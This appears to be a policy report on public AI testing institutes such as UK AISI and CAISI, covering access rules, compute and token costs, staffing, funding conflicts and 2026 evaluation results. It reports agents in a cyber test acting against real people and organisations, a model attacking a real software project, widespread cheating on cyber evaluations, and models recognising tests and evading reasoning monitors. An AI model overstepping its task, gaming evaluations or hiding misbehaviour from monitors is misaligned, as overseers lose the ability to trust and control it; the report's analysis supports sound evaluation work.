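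A British law would have to specify what developers must submit. eWeek notes that the law could cover either the base model alone or the whole agent, including its tools, passwords and network access. This matters because an agent might be able to break into a power company even if it is built on a model that can only write text and couldn't do so by itself.

Even a well-drafted law might not have given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but Anthropic was not offering this one to British customers. If the US government turned its request into an export ban, a developer could not obey both governments and would probably obey its own. British users might then wait longer for new models, or never get them. A legal power still seems worth having as a fallback. It would help when a company is reluctant for commercial reasons, and companies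 that know the government can demand access to a model have more reason to offer it early.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expects the American government to be the lasting problem. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes depending on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". His prediction fits the September request better than the October reversal, but a government that changed course within weeks could do so again.

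Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that UK AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, but argue that it has much to offer besides testing before release. They want the institute to support the wider assurance sector, for instance by developing Inspect into the standard tool for public bodies, private firms and labs. New firms could then enter the market more cheaply.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want UK AISI to help create demand for assurance. Some buyers, such as operators of critical infrastructure, may need British firms that can evaluate models to a high standard, which they call sovereign assurance. UK AISI would help write the requirements, and UKAS, the national accreditation service, could certify the firms that meet them. The institute would also do more research on neglected subjects, such as how to identify an AI agent and trace its actions. In a related EU investment,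 ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where energy, finance and health organisations can try AI tools on mock networks.

Much of this work could continue if the US government again blocked testers' access to frontier models. A firm that checks how a power company uses a released model can buy ordinary access to that model, just as the bank's testers could for their chatbot. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the plan would need a political decision to widen UK AISI's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. Advising buyers would take staff time away from testing new models.

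A larger assurance sector would not replace testing of new models, because a certified firm with only customer access could not examine an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Someone in Britain would still need access to the model before its release to do that.

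## Compute, money and staff

An institute with permission to test a model still has to pay for the tests and find people to run them. Training a frontier model, testing one and inspecting an open-weight one take very different amounts of compute, though public debate often treats it as a single need. No public institute could afford to train a frontier model, and none needs to. Most could manage to inspect an open-weight model. Small-scale testing is affordable, but a thorough test can use up a large part of a small institute's budget.

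### What training, testing and inspection each require

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training runs often achieve around 40% of that. The whole machine would need

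5 × 10²⁶ / (5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about seven years, to train one model that rivals have since overtaken.

Testing is far cheaper. If an institute sets an agent 100 tasks, runs each ten times and allows 5 million tokens per run, the test uses up to 5 billion tokens, which cost $50,000 at $10 per million. Real prices depend on the model and on how much it writes. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. An agent that read nine tokens for each one it wrote would have cost $7 per million, or $35,000 for all 5 billion. The institute needs no supercomputer to test a closed model, because the model runs on servers that the developer controls.

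Inspection requires hardware because the institute has to hold a copy of the model. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so the institute needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, 11 of Isambard-AI's 96-gigabyte chips, or four of Nvidia's newer 288-gigabyte chips.

That only loads the model. For each token, Kimi K2 computes 7,168 numbers at the end of each of its 61 layers. Saving them all at two bytes each takes about 0.87 megabytes per token, or 87 terabytes for 100 million tokens. A researcher who studies one layer needs only 1.4 terabytes. Retraining the whole model takes much more memory than loading it, because standard methods use around 16 bytes per parameter. That would require at least 167 of Isambard-AI's chips. Other methods need less memory because they train a small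 add-on and leave the original weights unchanged.

| Need | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model like Grok 4 | All of Isambard-AI for about seven years |
| Testing | 1,000 agent runs of 5 million tokens | $50,000 at $10 per million tokens |
| Inspection | A trillion-parameter open-weight model | 11 of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips, plus storage |

### Why thorough tests cost more

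Five million tokens is a small allowance for a hard task. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. At that allowance, the 1,000 runs above, which cover one model in one subject, would use 100 billion tokens and cost $1 million, a tenth of CAISI's annual budget.

An evaluator can reduce the bill by giving the large token allowance only to the hardest tasks. If 20 of the 100 tasks got 100 million tokens per run and the rest got 5 million, the total would be 24 billion tokens, or $240,000.

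The allowance also affects the result, and AISI found that raising it changed how fast frontier models seemed to improve. Because low allowances understate a model's skill, an institute that can't afford higher ones will tend to report that a model is safer than it is. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper based on consultations with researchers and funders in ten countries, warns that such an evaluator reports "the limits of its budget as the limits of the system".

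Testing may become more expensive. According to the same white paper, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026. If token use grew in proportion, the cost of testing models at their limit would rise almost sixfold in a year at constant prices. The price of a given level of ability tends to fall quickly, but institutes have to test the newest models, which are often the most expensive.

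### What the budgets cover

The published figures are hard to compare because they cover different things.

| Body | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million per financial year; over 100 technical staff | The whole institute, including research and policy work |
| CAISI | $10 million a year (2026) | The whole centre |
| INESIA | No comparable total | Four existing bodies, each with its own budget and staff |
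| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff planned (2024) | Lawyers, economists and policy staff as well as technical experts |
| Confiance.ai | €45 million over four years (announced in 2021) | Industrial methods and tools |

INESIA's resources are the hardest to estimate. The French government set it up without creating a new legal entity, and counting all of its members' resources would greatly overstate its own. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI alone has more than 600 staff, but most of them protect ordinary computer systems. The EU AI Office's total staff count would similarly overstate its work on AI assurance, because the office also promotes AI and coordinates enforcement of the AI Act.

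UK AISI is clearly the best funded of the specialised evaluators. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. If the government spread this over three years, the institute's annual budget would rise by about 60%.

The labs still spend far more than public institutes. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly 80 times UK AISI's annual budget and 700 times CAISI's. An evaluator doesn't need that much, since most of the money went on developing models. The difference matters more when a lab can run its own tests thousands of times and an outside institute can check only a few of them.

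Other countries are starting with less. In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council approved an AI security institute based on two existing agencies. Canada's institute has a research programme of about C$27 million, according to the Paris Peace Forum. The white paper argues that how funders allocate money is a bigger obstacle than the total amount. Governments, charities and research councils each fund their own field, so work that combines AI with cybersecurity often doesn't fit any of their budgets.

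### Time on public supercomputers

AISI reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing through the UK's AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, and the UK's programme for even larger machines. That figure is the value of computers shared by many users, so it is not comparable to an institute's budget.

Priority access to compute is valuable because demand is high. Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million hours of chip time. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million hours in a year if every chip ran continuously. The fund, which invests public money in British AI companies, responded by doubling the compute available to the start-ups it supports.

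An inspection project would add very little to that queue, since twelve chips for a month come to less than 9,000 chip-hours. Agent tests on a large open-weight model need more chips, because the institute must run many copies of the model at once to finish in a reasonable time.

On the continent, EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, had selected 19 AI Factories by October 2025. These centres offer supercomputer time and technical help, mainly to start-ups, small companies and researchers. A university group can apply for time as a research project to study an open-weight model. France also has Jean Zay, a national research machine near Paris with 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips, 13 of which could together hold Kimi K2. French and other European researchers can therefore probably get enough hardware to inspect open-weight models.

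The application process suits planned studies better than urgent tests, because an institute that has a new model for five days can't wait weeks for a committee to allocate computing time. The Paris Peace Forum adds that public systems offer little compute set up for realistic cyber tests, which may need a mock company network running alongside the model.

Supercomputers also don't help pay for tests of closed models. Isambard-AI can't run GPT-6 Astra unless OpenAI hands over the weights, so the institute has to buy tokens or get them free. A new supercomputer helps government researchers inspect open models, but government evaluators may still be short of money to test closed ones.

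### Recruitment and pay

In 2025, UK AISI advertised technical jobs at salaries of £65,000 to £145,000. That year, Anthropic advertised jobs for researchers who study the internals of models at $315,000 to $560,000, excluding shares. The midpoint of Anthropic's range is about £330,000. Before pensions and taxes, paying 100 people that much would cost £33 million, half of UK AISI's current budget. Paying them £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million.

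Britain's AISI has recruited well despite this, growing from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 now. Early access to new models is part of the attraction, since few other jobs outside the labs offer it. The institute also opened an office in San Francisco, where many of the people it wants to hire live.

Smaller institutes have less to offer recruits. The Paris Peace Forum's respondents describe a shortage of people who understand both machine learning and practical computer security. They say labs attract these people with higher pay and better computing. Universities and funders make the shortage worse by rewarding researchers who stay within one discipline. A measurement laboratory can train a statistician to evaluate chatbots, but it would struggle to train someone to recognise a new kind of cyberattack in a 13-million-token transcript.

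Politics may make it hard for CAISI to keep its leaders. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre six months earlier. The move could give the centre's work more influence, but a centre with $10 million a year can't easily replace three senior people.

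### The cost of secure test environments

An institute that tests AI agents' hacking skills has to stop them from attacking anyone outside the exercise. In July 2026, some agents in a UK AISI cyber test acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting real-world harm, but the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations.

AISI resumed most testing at the end of September. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a review of how the institute designs tests and their environments. Several teams worked on the changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

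Each change uses staff time or money. Inspect calls the model from outside the sandbox, so an evaluator can cut the sandbox off from the internet. But agents often need to download tools, so engineers must copy the tools into the sandbox beforehand or allow connections to a short list of sites. A strict list may also make the model look less capable than it is, because a real attacker would have the whole internet. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default.

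If a cheaper model monitored the run live and read all 5 billion tokens from the earlier example at $1 per million, it would add $5,000, or 10%, to the token bill. Staffing costs more, because someone has to be available at all hours to judge alerts. The software could instead stop runs automatically, but it would sometimes ruin a legitimate one.

The design review deals with a less obvious cause, which is that faulty instructions in some of the July tasks led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. Checking that every task has a permitted solution takes specialists a long time. It also improves the measurements, because failure on an impossible task is not evidence about skill.

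UK AISI could pause its riskiest tests for two months and put several teams on repairs. An institute with ten engineers would have had to stop much of its other work to make similar repairs.

### Depending on the companies under test

The largest recent contribution from frontier labs to a British public project went to a body that does not mainly test models. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced on 24 October 2026, will use AI to detect biological threats early and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) sets out who provides what:

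- The government provides £100 million.
- OpenAI provides £100 million in compute and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models.
- Anthropic provides up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that none of the companies' contribution is cash. This makes the headline figure of £300 million somewhat misleading. A company values credits at the price customers pay, so if serving the model costs it half that price, £100 million of credits costs it £50 million. The lab also can't use model credits to pay a biologist, buy a freezer or switch to a rival's model.

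Supporters of the deal have a good practical argument. A lab that designs vaccines with AI needs the strongest models, and without the credits it would have to pay the same companies for them. The credits let the government spend its own £100 million on scientists and equipment. Relying on two competing suppliers is also less risky for the lab than relying on one, and Google DeepMind has said it will look to provide access to its models as well.

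The objection is that these companies' products are part of the risk. If the lab's scientists discovered that a sponsor's model made it much easier to design a dangerous virus, they would have to report on a company that supplies up to a third of their resources. They might still report it, but the company could decline to renew the credits, and by then the lab would have built its methods around that company's models. The Treasury's announcement welcomed the credits from two American companies, though it also quoted AI minister Kanishka Narayan as saying, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

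The arrangement would be more troubling at UK AISI, whose job includes judging those models. The government has rightly used public money for the institute's £120 million expansion, but companies help fund some of its research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers of the institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. The project had £27 million by February 2026. Public agencies from Britain, Canada and Australia also contribute, and the grants go to other researchers, so a company gains little control over the institute's evaluations by contributing.

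Free tokens make an evaluator depend on the developer more directly. The evaluator METR takes no payment from labs for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and credits. A public institute that needs $1 million of tokens for a thorough test will be tempted to do the same. The developer then influences how thoroughly the institute can test, even if nobody at the company reads the results before publication. Governments could avoid this by paying for tokens from the evaluation budget, or by requiring developers to supply them under a fixed rule that applies to every model.

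Staff also move between the labs and the institutes. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI before that. People with this experience know which questions to ask and where a company's own tests are likely to be weak. They may also share the company's assumptions, have friends there, or hope to return. A public institute could reduce the risk of bias by requiring staff to declare any shares they hold and keeping them off evaluations of a recent employer, but a strict rule would exclude some of the few people with the necessary skills.

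There is some evidence that UK AISI can criticise partners it depends on. It published an account of the July incident, which involved models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both companies back the Alignment Project. However, outsiders can't know whether the institute has softened or dropped other findings.

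Charitable funding avoids this conflict but can disappear suddenly. According to the Paris Peace Forum, a fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. When the exchange collapsed in 2022, the fund disappeared and its grantees immediately lost their support.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a body that would fund and accredit evaluators, because companies now run their own safety tests or choose who does. It overstates the case by saying that safety claims rely entirely on such tests, given the work of CAISI and UK AISI. But separating payment for evaluators from their selection is a sound idea. Companies could pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, and the clearinghouse could choose the evaluator. Britain already funds its main financial regulator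 through fees on the firms it supervises. That works because those firms, unlike a company that gives credits voluntarily, can't withdraw the money when they dislike a decision.

### Whether Europe should pool its institutes

Europe has many institutes with relevant skills, but none has UK AISI's resources for testing frontier models. One way to combine them is the network of evaluators around INESIA that CIANum has proposed. The Paris Peace Forum wants funders and researchers to agree on a joint research plan, because teams that use different tests, different model access and different amounts of compute can't build on each other's findings.

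Institutes can measure a model's skills more precisely by sharing tasks. Suppose five institutes each write 40 cyber tasks and a model solves half of them. Each institute's score has a standard error of about 7.9 percentage points. If they put their tasks into one test of 200, the standard error falls to 3.5 points. They could also combine their token budgets. If each can afford 20 million tokens per attempt, together they could afford 100 million, which might reveal skills that none of them would have found alone.

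A single European centre would have other advantages. It could maintain one secure test network instead of five, keep engineers on call at night, and offer specialists a team large enough to be worth joining. Developers would have one place to send a model, so fewer people could leak it. The EU AI Office is an obvious partner because the Commission already has the power to demand access.

One reason to keep the institutes separate is that they have different expertise. A centre in Brussels would be unlikely to write Luxembourgish language exams, and it would know less than IRT SystemX about inspecting welds. This work needs little compute, so merging the institutes would save little money. Separate teams can also catch each other's mistakes. National security agencies would probably refuse to give a shared centre details of weaknesses in their countries' power grids.

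Merging institutes would also take years of negotiation over where the centre should be and who should run it. France and Germany have both avoided this at home by building on existing agencies. The international network of government institutes is a lighter model, since its members work together but keep their own staff. Bilateral agreements are another, such as the joint statement on AI safety and security that Britain and Germany published in June 2026.

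Europe could set up a common fund to buy tokens, pay for a secure test network and reserve supercomputer time for urgent evaluations. LNE, Fraunhofer, LIST and others could then bring their own tasks and lend staff for a few months at a time. At $1 million per thorough test, a fund of $20 million a year could pay for testing five models in three subjects and leave $5 million for the network and the people who run it. The whole fund would be less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Recruiting the perhaps 20 or 30 people needed to design the tests and interpret the results would be harder, because the labs and UK AISI want the same people.

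## What public tests of frontier models have found

Public testing is worth paying for only if it finds things that governments and developers would not have learned otherwise. In 2026 the institutes published results on hacking, persuasion, and how far Chinese models trail American ones. One led to official action within a day, while others seem to have changed little so far.

### Three OpenAI models on a hardened network

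A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an AI agent tries to break into. UK AISI's engineers planted a weak route for agents to find in their earlier ranges, but not in the newest one, Zero Energy. Its stated purpose is to test whether models can find and exploit a way in by themselves (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

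The institute tried three OpenAI models on it, with their cyber safeguards off and no internet access.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra solved this network in all twelve runs, so we can say with 95% confidence that it would succeed at least 78% of the time, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, since all twelve runs attacked the same one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also weaker evidence than they look because, as the institute acknowledges, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

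Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several other limits. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching it, so the test can't show whether a model would escape notice on a real network. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. A configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended. They began like an attacker who already had a foothold, though without passwords. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a hardened network than about getting into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version.

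Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

OpenAI had already published much the same conclusion in its system card of 17 November, the safety report that came with GPT-6.2 Astra. The company rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in its own risk framework. UK AISI confirmed the rating on a network that OpenAI had not designed. UK AISI also intends to run other labs' models on Zero Energy, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI could hardly make that comparison itself, because its rivals would not give it their unreleased models.

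It is less clear whether the test changed the release. UK AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model a few days later. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched with tighter safeguards on riskier cyber requests and stricter vetting for customers who want fuller access. The timing is consistent with the institute's findings having prompted these changes, but OpenAI's own "Critical" rating also gave it reason enough to make them.

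The effect on public advice is easier to see. In response, the NCSC published Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Chatbots against professional canvassers

UK AISI and Oxford researchers tested persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In earlier experiments in the series, AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. For the third study, the researchers recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

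In the fourth study, which used real money, the AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations. To find out why people gave, the researchers asked them to rate their conversation partner on 14 items covering seven techniques chosen in advance, including making people anticipate regret and getting them to commit step by step. These ratings are weak evidence of why people gave, because people often don't know what persuaded them.

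The comparison has two weaknesses. Everybody wrote instead of speaking, so canvassers used to working on doorsteps or by telephone could not rely on their voice and manner, a disadvantage the AI did not share. Also, only 19 canvassers took part, all from one firm. More conversations with the same canvassers would narrow the confidence interval without showing how well others would do.

A frontier lab could have run this study, since it has the models and can afford the canvassers, but it would have had less reason to publish the result. A company that sells chatbots gains little from evidence that they can persuade people to give up money. No clear public evidence shows that the study changed a model or delayed a release, but it may still help regulators. The EU's code of practice requires providers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and a provider or regulator can now compare a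 new model with skilled humans as well as with last year's model.

### American and British tests of Chinese models

CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. This lag is the time between the best closed models first reaching a level of performance and the open model reaching it. CAISI combined benchmarks from several subjects, so a model could be four months behind in mathematics and a year behind in another subject and still get the same overall figure.

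CAISI (2026) was slightly more favourable about GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

DeepSeek and Z.ai can publish their own benchmark scores, but neither has much reason to advertise that it is half a year behind. CAISI also has an interest in the results, because it belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. But its work is easier to check than most evaluations, because a sceptic can download the model and rerun whichever tests are public.

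A joint test is harder to dismiss as one country's opinion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July, with the weights due by the 27th. The two institutes published their assessment in July before the weights were due, when a warning would still have been of some use, though neither could have stopped the release. Their agreement is also less independent than it seems, since both run their tests on Inspect.

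This is the closest thing so far to an international verdict on a named frontier model. The testers in the joint exercise that included France deliberately left the models unnamed.

### Whether open-weight models can stand in for closed ones

An institute without special access can always test open-weight models, but how much those tests show about closed models depends largely on how far apart the two are in capability. UK AISI measured this gap in hacking with a set of 70 narrow tasks and a cyber range. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes the tasks as having four levels of difficulty, from work that needs no technical training to problems for experts. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models that were four to seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

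CAISI put the same DeepSeek model's lag at eight months. The two results are compatible because one covers hacking and the other averages several subjects, so an institute that quotes a lag has to say what it measured.

The gap can also be expressed as a difference in ability. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) estimates that the length of software task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. A closed model that is *m* months ahead would then handle tasks 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long, which is about 2.2 times for four months and 3.8 times for seven. If the best closed model could do tasks that take a skilled human 27 hours, the best open one would manage tasks of between 7 and 12.5 hours. This is only an illustration, because it combines a lag measured on hacking with a growth rate measured on software tasks.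 A doubling time of 4.2 months, an earlier METR estimate reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, would lower the factors to 1.9 and 3.2.

Zero Energy shows how misleading such a gap can be. Suppose an institute had only open-weight models in December 2026, and they were still four to seven months behind closed models. Its models would have roughly the abilities of closed models from May to early August. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed Zero Energy every time. The institute would probably have reported that no model could break the network, even though OpenAI had released one that could three months earlier.

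That would be a serious failure for a body certifying a new model, because a certificate has to describe the model people will use. Even testing an earlier version of the same model may not be enough. When UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, the checkpoint completed a range that no model had completed before. AISI concluded that its estimate of what frontier models can do can change with later iterations of a single model.

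A lag matters much less to someone developing a method. The builders of a range can use an open model to check that the logs record every command, that the agent can't get out of the sandbox, and that the scorer registers the agent's successes. Researchers looking for signs of test recognition inside a model need its weights, and so do those doing some kinds of research on safeguards. In October 2026, UK AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable after further training.

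Older models can be inadequate even for building tests. If no open model solves any of 50 new tasks, the test writer can't tell whether the tasks are hard or broken. If a frontier model solved one, the test writer would know that task was hard rather than broken. Reviewers who had read only weaker models' transcripts would also have had no reason to look for agents doing original security research.

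Open-weight models also deserve their own tests, because users can remove their safeguards and pass copies around, which UK AISI calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Since open-weight models lag behind closed ones, tests of closed models give early warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model with similar hacking skill would arrive between January and April 2027. This forecast is rough, but defenders who wait for a test of that open-weight model will lose several months of preparation.

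### When models solve every test

UK AISI has been running out of hard cyber ranges. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. A newer Mythos Preview checkpoint then solved it in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. AISI had said it would move on to ranges with hardened networks, active monitoring and staff responding to attacks. The Zero Energy range added the hardened network, and the Astra models solved the range at the first attempt. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

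A test that every new model passes can't show which model is stronger or how far any model's abilities extend beyond the test. Time and cost still provide some basis for comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra on the same network and cost about 40% as much. The institute can also make the range harder without building a new one, for example by adding people who respond to the attack.

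Private testers still have some unsolved problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates on FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. That may be chance, or people may be poor judges of which tasks will be difficult for a model. Either way, testers can't assume from its name that the elite level will stay difficult for models.

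Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous capabilities because it removes one way of arguing that a model is safe. In 2024 UK AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, in which a developer shows that its model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Nobody could now make that argument convincingly for the Astra models. OpenAI has to argue instead that its safeguards work, and an outside tester has to check whether they do. UK AISI also tests safeguards, and in February 2026 it published an automated technique that finds ways around even the best-defended systems. To try such attacks before a launch, an institute needs the developer to supply both the model and the safeguards.

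High scores can also come from cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to read the transcripts before reporting that a model has passed.

### When models recognise a test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 2% of them. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 90% of tests, they will see only 0.4%. The developer could report a fivefold improvement even though the successor is only better at recognising tests.

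OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). When UK AISI replayed the scenario in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Some of the improvement may be real, but the attack rate alone can't show how much, because models may also behave better when they think they are being tested.

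In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would act if humans could not constrain them. On this view, models will look more and more aligned whether or not they are.

His argument is strong for tests of what a model tends to do and weaker for tests of what it can do. The Astra models got through Zero Energy, and that result holds even if they knew the company was imaginary. A model that suspects a test may behave well or fail on purpose, so recognition mostly makes reassuring results, such as a clean record or a low score, harder to trust, and doesn't weaken evidence of a dangerous skill.

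Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, though UK AISI's July incident shows what can go wrong when agents can reach real targets. They can also examine the model's internals, but this requires white-box access, and the methods do not yet work reliably. Monitoring models in actual use would avoid the problem of artificial tests, but the developers hold the usage data.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

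On 29 November, UK AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They stress how unsure they are, but they think that if nothing changes, AI could improve more quickly than people's "ability to oversee and control" it, and that this could do serious harm. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) gives the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

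The directors also wrote to the Prime Minister that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is awkward for anyone who hopes to certify frontier models soon, because a certifier needs a method that gives known results under known conditions, and by their account nobody has one for future models.

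Burnham answered with four principles: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent verification, and using AI for good. He suggested independent experts might work inside the labs. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents human control as a principle for nations to unite behind, and Burnham hopes for an agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also told the committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from victims getting better at noticing AI or quicker to blame it.

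Byrne, the MP questioning him, raised a difficulty with independent verification. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. An expert inside a lab could see everything and still be unable to tell the public much.

### Whether the tests constrain anyone

By October 2026, people in Westminster were openly asking whether UK AISI was still fit for purpose. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. Critics say that public testing reassures people without constraining anyone. A company can tell its customers that a government institute examined its model, even though the institute has no power to block the model's release.

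The critics' best example is the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI found that the model could break through the hardest network the institute had ever built, and OpenAI launched it within a week of the tests. The public saw the results two weeks after the launch. OpenAI added safeguards to the model, and they may be good enough, but the company alone made the decision to release it. The institute's published scores are for the model without those safeguards, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether that decision was sound.

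The complaint that the institute wants to reassure people is less convincing, since it published Zero Energy and told the Prime Minister that AI might outrun human control. Most of its 2026 results have been alarming, and it has usually published their limitations with them.

There is also some evidence that developers fix problems testers find. Anthropic has said it changed its defences after government researchers got around early versions of its safeguards. This is better evidence than the timing of OpenAI's launch because Anthropic itself linked the changes to the testing, though it also had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. Developers could settle more of these cases by publishing what testers reported, when they reported it and what changed as a result, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

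Governments and defenders have so far made more visible use of the results than the labs have. The NCSC used Zero Energy to tell organisations to reconsider their defences. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which is exploring how to use frontier models to protect public services, cites UK AISI's evaluations in its case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Burnham told the committee that he intervened partly because of the institute's advice. None of this obliges developers to act, and Burnham's principles have no legal force, but a hospital that repairs its network because of a test result is safer even if the lab ignores that result.
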